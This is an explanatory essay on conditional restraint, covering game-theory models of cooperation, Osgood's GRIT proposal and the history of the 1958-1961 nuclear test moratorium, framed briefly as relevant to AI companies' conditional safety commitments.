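# Conditional restraint in nuclear testing and climate policy, and what it suggests for AI safety commitments

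## What conditional restraint is and why it is hard to keep

Conditional restraint means holding back from something one could do, while saying publicly that this depends on what others do. Governments have practised it with nuclear weapons tests since 1958 and with greenhouse gas emissions since the late 2000s. They turn to it because the two simpler policies tend to fail. A country that stops alone may fall behind a rival that carries on, and a country that waits for its rivals to stop first may never stop, because they may be waiting too.

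Several companies that train the most capable AI models now make their safeguards, or how fast they proceed, depend partly on what competitors do. Each risks losing ground to a less careful rival, and none can easily see what the others are doing in their laboratories.

### Two kinds of condition

Under a withdrawal condition, restraint begins immediately and ends if a rival acts. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that the USSR would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and "even longer" if the United States also refrained (Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*). A moratorium is a declared suspension like this one, which no treaty requires. The nuclear powers had already kept one from 1958 to 1961.

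Under an activation condition, by contrast, restraint begins or increases only once others have acted or paid. For example, the European Union offered to deepen its planned emissions cut for 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable cuts.

The practical difference lies in who carries the early risk. With a withdrawal condition the promising party goes first and may find that nobody follows. With an activation condition it risks almost nothing, but two parties that make such promises to each other can both keep their word for decades without either of them stopping anything. (Some schemes try to get round this with offers to match whatever the least willing party does.)

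Either kind of promise has to settle several questions, and a vague answer to any of them leaves somebody a way out. The first is the trigger, the event that starts or ends the restraint. A nuclear explosion is a fairly clear trigger, whereas people can argue for years about whether another country's climate effort is "comparable". The second is who judges whether the trigger has occurred. If the promising party judges for itself, its rivals will suspect that it will reach whatever conclusion suits it. The third is the default, or what happens if nobody decides anything. Gorbachev's pause had an end date, so someone in Moscow had to choose to extend it, whereas an open-ended pause puts the burden on whoever wants to resume.

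The last element is notice, the time a party must wait between announcing its exit and acting on it. Long notice gives the rival time to prepare a response. It is also harder to promise for a party with poor readiness, meaning one that would need a long time to resume the suspended activity, because the notice period may add to that delay.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Game theorists study the underlying difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the usual version, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

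The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) illustrates this problem with a two-player game in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each player chooses to cooperate (here, to hold back) or to defect (to carry on), without knowing what the other will choose. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both carry on, each gets 1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A player therefore scores higher by defecting whether its rival holds back (5 points instead of 3) or carries on (1 instead of 0). Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

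The incentives change if the same two players meet repeatedly. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the player cares little about the future or if the relationship may soon end. Mutual restraint in every round is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ... = 3/(1 − d). A player that cheats today gains 2 points now but risks losing the payoffs from mutual restraint in later rounds.

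How much a side risks by cheating depends on how the other side responds. In the harshest form of withdrawal condition, a side holds back until its rival cheats and then never holds back again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described this strategy in comments on an early experiment in which two people played the game a hundred times. He noted that if the game has no fixed end, both players can follow the strategy without either having a reason to deviate. With Axelrod's payoffs, it deters cheating if d is at least 0.5.

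Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated game, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, beat thirteen other entries and a program that moved at random. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers all knew which program had won the first. Tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it achieved long runs of cooperation with programs that could have exploited a strategy less ready to retaliate.

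Because this strategy forgives, a cheat can defect, cooperate while being punished, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make this unprofitable, d must be at least two-thirds, compared with one-half under permanent retaliation.

With the same numbers, two players that copy each other faithfully but open with defection will never stop defecting, even if each intends to stop as soon as the other does. At d = 0.9, each collects 10 points in total, while two players that open with restraint collect 30 each. Opening with restraint loses little against a rival that always defects, since tit-for-tat scores 9 and permanent defection scores 10. Against a rival that reciprocates, tit-for-tat scores 30 and permanent defection scores 14. A player therefore does better to open with restraint if it puts the chance of meeting a reciprocator above one in seventeen.

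That result depends heavily on the assumption that a player who is exploited for one round loses only a single point. Where a rival can turn one round's lead into a lasting advantage, the player who holds back first can lose far more. The model also needs a relationship with no known end. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Axelrod also assumed that neither player can eliminate the other or walk away. He thought the major powers were a reasonable fit, since they can be quite sure of dealing with one another year after year.

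### Why slow detection matters

So far each side has learned at once what the other did. Suppose instead that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, and that restraint then ends for good. The cheat collects 5 points in each of those k rounds and 1 point in every round afterwards, which comes to (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d) in all. Honest restraint is still worth 3/(1 − d). Restraint therefore pays only when

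d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The table gives the lowest discount factor that satisfies this condition for each of several delays. It also gives the value of cheating to a player with a discount factor of 0.8, for whom honest restraint is worth 15 points.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | Value of cheating at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
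| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 21.6 |

This player keeps its promise if the rival can detect cheating within three rounds but breaks the promise if detection takes four, even though its values and patience are the same in both cases. If d is the chance that the relationship survives another round, a threshold of 0.50 means the players must expect about two rounds together, and a threshold of 0.84 means they must expect a little over six.

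The threshold also depends on how much the players dislike an open race. If mutual defection gave each player 2 points instead of 1, d^k would have to reach two-thirds, and with a four-round delay d would have to be at least 0.90. Deterring a party that expects to do tolerably well in a race therefore requires quicker detection.

Axelrod drew the same lesson for arms control, arguing that an agreement can be stable only if violations are detected soon enough. He gave the example of a ban on all nuclear tests, which had long been difficult because seismologists struggled to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Checking whether another party is keeping its word is called verification, and it is harder for promises made outside treaties. These typically lack agreed monitoring, as Bidgood and Revill observe, so each state must rely on its own satellites and sensors.

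The formula also leaves out sensor errors. A government that permanently ends its restraint at the first suspicious tremor may destroy the arrangement because of an earthquake, but waiting until it is certain adds rounds to k. Tit-for-tat has a related fault, since a single defection can echo back and forth between two players indefinitely. Axelrod suggested that returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" might work better. A notice period helps a little, because a party that announces its exit gets no unseen rounds, but it does not help against a party that cheats without notice.

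Axelrod's other remedy was to divide a large bargain into many small stages, so that a party gains little by cheating at any one stage compared with what later stages offer. A psychologist had built a strategy on small steps two decades earlier.

### Osgood's graduated steps

In a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois argued that every military move in the Cold War drew a matching move from the other side, and that the two powers might copy peaceful moves too. To end the arms race, he proposed that the United States take steps that were peaceful in themselves and that the Soviet Union could imitate, such as withdrawing from some foreign bases.

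His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, turned this into a scheme known as GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes its six rules:

- The risk in each step should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
- The steps should vary in kind and place, with scientific, economic and legal measures among them as well as disarmament.
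- The opponent should not be able to predict a step before its announcement.
- The intent to reduce tension must be sincere, because allies and enemies alike will soon notice if it is not.
- The government should announce each step publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite some reply.
- It should keep going for a considerable time, whether or not a reply comes at once.

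The last rule separates GRIT from tit-for-tat, in which a player stops cooperating after one unanswered move. Osgood expected the opponent to disbelieve the first signals, so he wanted several. GRIT also combines the two kinds of condition. A state invites a reply to its opening steps but takes them regardless, and it takes the larger, riskier steps only after the other side has moved.

It is doubtful that any government has deliberately followed the scheme. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he announced a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963. Sarah Bidgood notes in a 2021 article on GRIT that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by someone in Michigan, but this is weak evidence that he read it. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said many years later that he had only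 recently heard of GRIT, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. The events of 1963 can still be evidence about whether the pattern works, but they were probably not a trial of Osgood's plan.

The standard objection is that a rival may accept the concession and give nothing back. The sociologist Horowitz, who had some sympathy for the strategy, made a version of this objection in 1965 in *Unilateral Initiatives*. He argued that the strategy depended on the Soviet Union being willing and able to reciprocate, and that its advocates had underrated the national interests and ideology that kept the Cold War going. He also doubted that officials under stress would respond reasonably to a reasonable gesture. A rival can even ignore an offer without hurting its standing in public opinion if it can dismiss the offer as propaganda, which Bidgood and Revill say has happened to several offers.

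Osgood's defenders reply that the steps are too small to do much harm. In Bunn's summary, each one is small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. A step may not be able to be both, because a cynical government could also make a gesture that is easy to undo. Bidgood and Revill, who studied three American and Soviet initiatives, advise states that want reciprocation to choose measures that are costly and difficult to reverse. They acknowledge that three cases cannot settle the matter, but their advice is hard to reconcile with a scheme that protects the initiator mainly by letting it take its steps back. Osgood seems to have recognized the problem. When he restated his criteria in 1980, he listed ten, and Bidgood finds that they put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

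Bidgood, drawing on the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, identifies a further difficulty as the steps grow larger. The temptation to cheat rises with the stakes, and nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who reciprocates small steps will also reciprocate large ones.

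## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961: how it was made and kept

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no known nuclear weapon tests from November 1958 to the end of August 1961, although no treaty prevented them. They relied on public statements made at different times, with terms that never quite matched.

### What testing was for, and the pressure to stop

Weapon designers in the 1950s could not reliably calculate how a new bomb would behave, so they had to explode it. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the main design problem of the time. A fission bomb, called the primary, sets off a hydrogen bomb, and the early primaries made weapons so heavy that they were poorly suited to missiles. In 1955 the United States first tested a boosted primary, which contains a little deuterium and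 tritium. These two forms of hydrogen fuse once fission is under way and release many neutrons, which cause much more fission. Boosting made weapons smaller and lighter, but it starts only after the bomb has released a good deal of energy, so a small laboratory experiment could not show whether it would work.

In March 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe assessed the likely effects of a halt to nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the panel expected that by the end of 1958 the United States would be close to the practical limit for heavy warheads but still have far to go with light ones, which it wanted for submarine missiles and missile defence. The Soviet Union would be behind in nearly every weight class but would probably have warheads that met most of its major needs. The panel also expected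 the American weapons laboratories to decline during a halt, and to decline faster if their staff thought it permanent. Its members could not agree whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off.

The pressure to stop came mostly from fallout. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. An American explosion of 15 megatons in 1954 showered radioactive debris on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation probably contributed to the death of one of them. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons, denied that tests harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. (A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than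 11,000 deaths in the United States.)

President Eisenhower also thought testing was hurting the United States diplomatically. He told his National Security Council in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that a moratorium could put the Russians in a difficult position. The AEC and the Pentagon opposed a moratorium, and for four years he did not press for one.

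### The declarations of 1958

The Soviet Union acted first, on 31 March 1958, when its parliament, the Supreme Soviet, decreed a unilateral halt to all nuclear tests. A few days later, in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told the Chinese premier that the Soviet government would no longer consider itself bound if the other nuclear powers carried on testing. This withdrawal condition was odd because the United States and Britain could trigger it simply by continuing to test.

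The United States had already announced a large series of tests in the Pacific, Hardtack I, which began on 28 April. Bethe's panel had advised that stopping before the end of Hardtack was undesirable and practically not feasible. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviet Union had just finished a test series of unprecedented intensity and was now promising in bold headlines not to test again, while adding "in small type" that it might. Later that year Cumming, the State Department's head of intelligence, likewise argued in *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* that Moscow was exploiting a normal interval between its own tests, since its usual testing season ran from August through the autumn.

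Eisenhower's letter also proposed that technicians from both sides study how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev agreed, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. On 22 August, the day after it finished, the United States made its own offer. Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that if the other nuclear powers agreed in principle to negotiate a monitored ban, the United States would withhold its tests for one year from the start of the talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The offer therefore had both an activation condition and a withdrawal condition.

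Under the agreement he hoped to negotiate, the suspension could then continue from year to year if, at the beginning of each year, the inspection system was in place and working and there was satisfactory progress on other "major and substantial" arms control measures. He did not say who would decide whether these conditions were met. Bethe's panel had estimated that even its own smaller network of monitoring stations would take about two years to become fully operational, so the inspection requirement would have been almost impossible to meet at the first renewal.

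Khrushchev agreed to the talks but objected to the terms. The Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) forwarded Khrushchev's answers to a Pravda correspondent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. In them, Khrushchev said that a one-year suspension was meaningless because a country needed exactly a year to prepare its next series of tests. He also counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and said that these and the British tests had released the Soviet Union from its March promise.

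Each leader accused the other of stopping tests when his country had nothing to lose by it, and both were partly right. After a big test series, designers need months to analyse the results and prepare new devices. A moratorium therefore slows weapons development only a little at first, but more as untested designs accumulate.

The nuclear powers then hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic from late September. The United States had already completed one series, Hardtack I. It ran another in Nevada, Hardtack II, and fired 13 shots in the last seven days of October, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, but had to cut the series short when the date arrived.

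As the talks began, the Soviet government claimed the right to test until the number of its explosions since resuming tests equalled all American and British explosions since 31 March. Its UN representative circulated this position in Sobolev (1958), *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*. By the Soviet count, the United States alone had set off about fifty. The Soviet government would stop immediately only if the United States and Britain signed a permanent ban.

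Two Soviet tests followed in early November. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. He added that the United States would continue to hold back from testing "for the time being", but would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not shortly do the same. The Soviet Union did not test again for almost three years, and its matching rule did not reappear in the declarations of 1959.

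A strict tit-for-tat player would have answered with a test of its own. Eisenhower instead let one Soviet violation pass, while making clear that he had noticed it and that his patience was limited. This probably saved the moratorium in its first week. The United States gave up fairly little by forgiving the violation, since its busiest week of testing that year had ended only days earlier. "Violation" may also be the wrong word, since the Soviet government had never accepted the one-year suspension and had said openly that it would go on testing.

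### From a fixed term to an open-ended pause

The one-year American suspension was due to expire on 31 October 1959. By August the test-ban talks had stalled and were in recess until after a meeting between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Time reported that Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months, over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

The Soviet government made a new pledge on 28 August through its news agency, Tass. *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quoted the text. The Soviet Union would not resume tests if "the Western Powers" did not, and it would be free of the pledge "only in the case of resumption of nuclear weapons tests by them". The pledge had no end date and did not mention inspections or progress in other talks. On paper it was a much firmer commitment than anything the United States had offered,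 and the trigger was now clear, because the Western powers would have to resume testing.

Vice President Nixon, Secretary of State Christian Herter, the secretary of defence and other senior officials met in Washington that December to discuss what to do when the extension ran out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Herter did not want to commit to any definite period. He said officials should privately think of the moratorium as continuing from week to week, while telling the public that the United States had no present intention of resuming tests. Nixon worried that a week-to-week pause might in practice become indefinite. He thought the president could not order tests within the next sixty days or so unless the Soviet Union did something "egregious". The AEC's chairman, John McCone, reported that perhaps 80 per cent of the congressional committee on atomic energy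 wanted testing to resume right after 1 January.

In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced on 29 December that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after 31 December, but would not do so without giving notice. He did not say how much notice it would give. In the meantime, it would continue its weapons research, including "laboratory-type experimentation".

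As of January 1960, the Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the West did, and the United States had promised only to give notice before testing. American restraint no longer had an end date, so it would now continue by default.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Geneva talks were supposed to replace these declarations with a treaty, but they stalled mainly over verification. The Conference of Experts had concluded that 170 control posts, using air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and radio signals, could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, but only 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford point out that the experts were vague about who would staff the posts and how the international organisation would decide that a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

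Underground explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through the rock. One way to tell them apart is by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every station should record an initial push, whereas an earthquake involves rock slipping along a fault, so some stations record a push and others a pull. If the event is weak or distant, the first movement is lost in the background noise, and seismologists can detect the event but not identify it.

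Bethe's panel estimated that the Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a size that is still secret. With about 45 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, analysts could identify some 88 per cent of these as earthquakes, leaving about 300 that might be bombs. Counting only larger disturbances reduced the doubtful cases to about 35. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have to drill for radioactive samples at the site, and the panel warned that even there they would have difficulty finding the right spot.

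The experts at Geneva had based their estimate for underground tests largely on a single American shot. Hardtack II included several more, from which American scientists concluded that the proposed network would perform worse than previously thought. When the United States reported this at Geneva, the Soviet side resisted reopening the question and agreed to technical talks only in late 1959. The talks ended badly, with Eisenhower accusing the Soviet experts of being "politically guided" and calling their annex to the talks' report technically unsupportable. According to Burr and Montford, however, the American correction was mistaken, and the experts' original report had not significantly understated the difficulty of detecting underground tests.

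American scientists had also raised the possibility of decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In solid rock, a bomb crushes and shoves the material around it, producing a strong seismic wave. If the hole is big enough, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them much more gently. A large explosion would then look like a small one, or might escape notice. Larger bombs need larger holes, which makes this expensive. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the December meeting that a suitable hole would cost between $20 million and $50 million. He said that if one accepted decoupling, no system the experts could agree on would be adequate. But he questioned whether the Soviet Union would go to such trouble, remarking that one could also test a bomb behind the moon.

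Herter thought that uncertainty might even help, because a government planning a secret test might be more cautious if it did not know exactly what the other side's instruments could detect. This is a reasonable argument about a government that fears exposure, but it is less reassuring to the side that is holding back, which cannot be sure of detecting a test. At the same meeting the attorney general asked whether there was any evidence of Soviet underground tests. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said there was none whatsoever. The attorney general replied that history would judge them harshly if it turned out that the Soviets had been testing all along.

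### The threshold and the inspection quota

One solution to the difficulty of reliably identifying small underground explosions was to leave them out of the treaty. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in space, together with underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground shakes, and an increase of one unit means ten times as much ground motion. Seismic stations could measure it, but it does not correspond to any fixed size of bomb, since the same bomb shakes the ground less in soft rock and much less in a cavity. A country with a big enough cavity could therefore have tested quite large weapons without breaking the treaty.

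The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that all three powers also observe a moratorium on the smaller tests. By the spring, Burr and Montford write, only two large issues remained for the heads of government: how long that moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would have to allow. They were to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

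The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year in the early 1960s, a figure it derived from sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The usual Soviet figure was three. The difference considerably affects a cheat's risk of being caught. Twenty inspections at 20 per cent implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If inspectors choose among these at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one, the chance of catching at least one of n secret tests is 1 − 0.8ⁿ with 20 inspections and 1 − 0.97ⁿ with three.

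| Secret tests | Chance of exposure with 20 inspections a year | Chance of exposure with 3 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 29 | Over 99% | 59% |

The last row is there because Los Alamos alone fired 29 tests of boosted designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series. A country that wanted to develop new weapons in secret would probably need many tests, and even the Soviet quota would have made that fairly risky. Neither quota would have done much to deter a single test. The real chance of detection could be lower than the table shows, because inspectors might well fail to find the site, or higher, because they would not choose where to inspect at random.

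Inspection also mattered to both sides for reasons other than catching cheats. Burr and Montford note that Eisenhower valued it as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He therefore had a reason to refuse them even if he never intended to test. Soviet negotiators at first wanted control posts staffed mainly by the host country and what amounted to a veto over inspections, though they later dropped the veto. On the American side, Herter was willing to accept an imperfect system that would discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one, and a treaty needed the Senate's consent.

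Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, suggest that another reason the subject became so complicated was that American planners tended to model arms control on bodies such as the United Nations, without much thought about what organisation a particular monitoring task required.

### Experiments that were not quite tests

None of the declarations defined a nuclear test. This hardly mattered for a bomb of several kilotons, but in 1959 the American laboratories ran into a problem at very small yields.

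A weapon is "one-point safe" if it produces no significant nuclear explosion when an accident sets off its conventional explosive at a single point. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported that the result seemed to depend heavily on which point it was, which put the safety of four weapon systems already in service in doubt. Normally the laboratory would have settled the question with nuclear tests. Instead it proposed hydronuclear experiments, in which conventional explosive compresses a weapon core containing much less uranium or plutonium than a real one. The team would start with too little material for any chain reaction and add small amounts from one shot to the next, stopping as soon as they had learned enough.

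These experiments could release a trace of nuclear energy. At the December meeting Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates called this "a problem of definition within a definition". Kistiakowsky thought the government could call the shots experiments rather than tests. McCone objected that the press would call them weapons tests, which would serve Soviet propaganda as well as an actual resumption of testing. Yet on 18 December he advised Eisenhower to approve the series, on the understanding that no shot would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos learned of the approval in a message dated 31 December, which included a ruling that this sort of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Eisenhower had publicly referred to laboratory-type experimentation two days earlier.

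The first shot was on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, underground and in secret, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest, in June 1961, released the energy of four-tenths of a pound of explosive, or roughly one five-millionth of a kiloton. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos knew about the programme until Kistiakowsky described it in his memoirs in 1976.

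Thorn and Westervelt make a good case that the experiments did not undermine the moratorium. They could contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, and they led to a safer version of a bomb that was later in a crash at Palomares in Spain, where its explosive went off without a nuclear yield. But the experiments had some military value. Much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work within a year, and the experiments rebuilt part of the skill the laboratory would need to resume testing, which improved American readiness during the moratorium.

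The United States decided by itself that the moratorium allowed these shots, and told nobody. Foreign seismographs could not have detected them, and the Soviet government had no chance to say whether it thought they were allowed or to claim the same right. The question of which experiments a ban should allow came up again in the test ban talks of the late 1970s, when the Carter administration decided internally to permit experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds.

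### France

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. It tested again in the atmosphere on 1 April and 27 December 1960 and on 25 April 1961. These tests broke no commitment, because France had not taken part in the Geneva talks or promised not to test.

In his letter to Zhou Enlai, Khrushchev argued for stopping quickly because only three countries had nuclear weapons, and agreement would become harder once others had them. Yet his government's pledge of August 1959 depended on what "the Western Powers" did, without naming them. The same statement also mentioned an agreement with the American and British governments, and the matching rule of 1958 had counted only those two countries' explosions, so the natural reading leaves France out. But France was a member of NATO, and a Soviet official who wanted to could read the phrase as including it. The worry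 that allies might share their results also had some basis. McCone had remarked in December 1959 that the British no longer needed to test because of what the Americans were telling them.

The Soviet Union did not resume testing in 1960, but the French tests gave it a grievance it could use at any time. Neither the United States nor Britain could remove it, because neither could make France stop testing. Eisenhower's 1958 offer had avoided this problem by naming the Soviet Union as the only country whose tests would release the United States from its commitment.

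### The position in early 1961

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the moratorium had no agreed text, no inspections and no fixed duration. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were pressing him to resume testing, and Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his military. Still, none of the three powers was known to have tested since November 1958. Each had a strong reason not to resume first, because the one that did would have to answer to a world public frightened of fallout.

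American officials had not settled whether the moratorium was good for the United States. In March 1961 a panel under the physicist James Fisk sent Kennedy's disarmament adviser a new study of detection, evasion and weapons development. Fisk left out the section that was to compare the military effects of a ban with those of unlimited testing, because the panel was still considering it (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). Bethe's group had failed to agree on the same question three years earlier.

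However, its report passed on a 1957 American intelligence forecast that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and ran a fairly high risk of detection, it would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West rather than cheat.

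## How the moratorium ended in 1961 and led to a treaty in 1963

The American forecast of 1957 proved right. On the evening of 30 August 1961, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests, and blamed the West. The first explosion followed on 1 September. Soviet engineers had been preparing for at least six months, while the United States had prepared very little.

### From Vienna to the end of August

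Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, took new concessions to Geneva on 21 March 1961, including fewer control posts on Soviet territory. His Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, spoke the same day and toughened the Soviet terms. He wanted the inspection system run by a three-member board, soon known as the troika, instead of a single administrator. The board's Soviet member would have had a veto. Tsarapkin also hinted that France was testing on behalf of its NATO allies. Jacobson and Stein call the hint blatantly false, since the French devices were too simple to interest American or British designers and Soviet monitoring must have shown this.

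Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June. Khrushchev said that more than three inspections a year would amount to espionage, and that a test ban on its own was not worth much. But he told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did.

According to the Soviet record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev said to Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, on 26 July that he had told Kennedy "we will follow you" if the Americans began tests. He said his scientists wanted test explosions for a 100-megaton bomb, and he had suggested to them that the Americans might test first and so make things easier.

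Khrushchev had some reason to hope that the United States would resume testing first. In February 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Kennedy to resume unless the negotiators reached agreement within sixty days, and a Gallup poll in July found more than two-to-one support for resuming. In early August a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, though there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. The Joint Chiefs disputed the report. Kennedy sided with the panel for the moment, but Burr and Montford quote him telling the National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He held back mainly because he wanted support for a treaty at the United Nations that autumn. His officials were thinking of tests no earlier than 1962, so the United States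 might well have resumed first if Khrushchev had waited another year.

### The resumption and the American reply

Two days after Dean offered further concessions in Geneva, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. According to Time, it named France's tests in the Sahara and West German rearmament as the chief causes, and said it had decided to do so "with a heavy heart". It also said Soviet scientists had worked out designs for bombs of up to 100 megatons. The first test took place in the atmosphere over Central Asia, 49 hours after Muscovites heard the news.

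Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, apparently wanted to announce American tests at once, but Kennedy preferred to let the Soviet Union take the blame alone. On 3 September he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the three powers immediately agree to stop atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with no international inspection, and sign by 9 September. No Western government had previously accepted that its own instruments were good enough to police any ban. Jacobson and Stein write that the officials who drafted the offer would have honoured it, but their main aim was to embarrass the Soviet Union and none seriously expected it to accept.

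Kennedy then weakened the offer on 5 September, four days before it expired, by ordering American tests underground and in the laboratory. Two days later, Khrushchev complained to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that Kennedy had acted "without waiting for our response", according to the Soviet record (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961). Khrushchev formally refused the offer on 9 September. His terms were that testing could end only if the West accepted his proposals for a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, according to a reposted news summary (Realtime 1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). The first American underground test took place on 15 September.

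Khrushchev had assured Nehru that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, and that no aircraft could drop one that size and escape. On 27 October the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode a bomb of 50 megatons or more, with only the Soviet bloc and Cuba voting against. Three days later a Soviet bomber dropped one over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It was the most powerful bomb ever made (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). American analysts estimated its yield at 58 megatons, though the usual figure today is about 50. Hans Bethe pointed out that it would have yielded 100 megatons or more with a casing of uranium instead of lead.

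Modern tallies, which draw on figures the governments released much later, give these numbers of tests:

| Country | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 59 | 79 |
| United States | 10 | 96 |
| Britain | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 |

The Soviet Union conducted all its 1961 tests after 31 August. Outsiders counted fewer tests than it conducted. Kennedy spoke of "more than 40" in the autumn series, and the JFK Library gives 31 for the three months of the series. Some of the tests they missed may have been too small for foreign stations to detect.

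### Why the Soviet Union resumed

Much of the evidence is what Khrushchev told foreigners, which shows how he wanted to justify the decision and only indirectly why he made it. The timing of the preparations is more informative. Jacobson and Stein report expert estimates that the series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or more. Preparations must therefore have been under way by March 1961, before the Vienna summit and the worst of the Berlin crisis, and may have begun soon after the Paris summit failed in May 1960. Khrushchev may still have made the final choice as late as August, since a government can prepare tests without having decided to carry them out.

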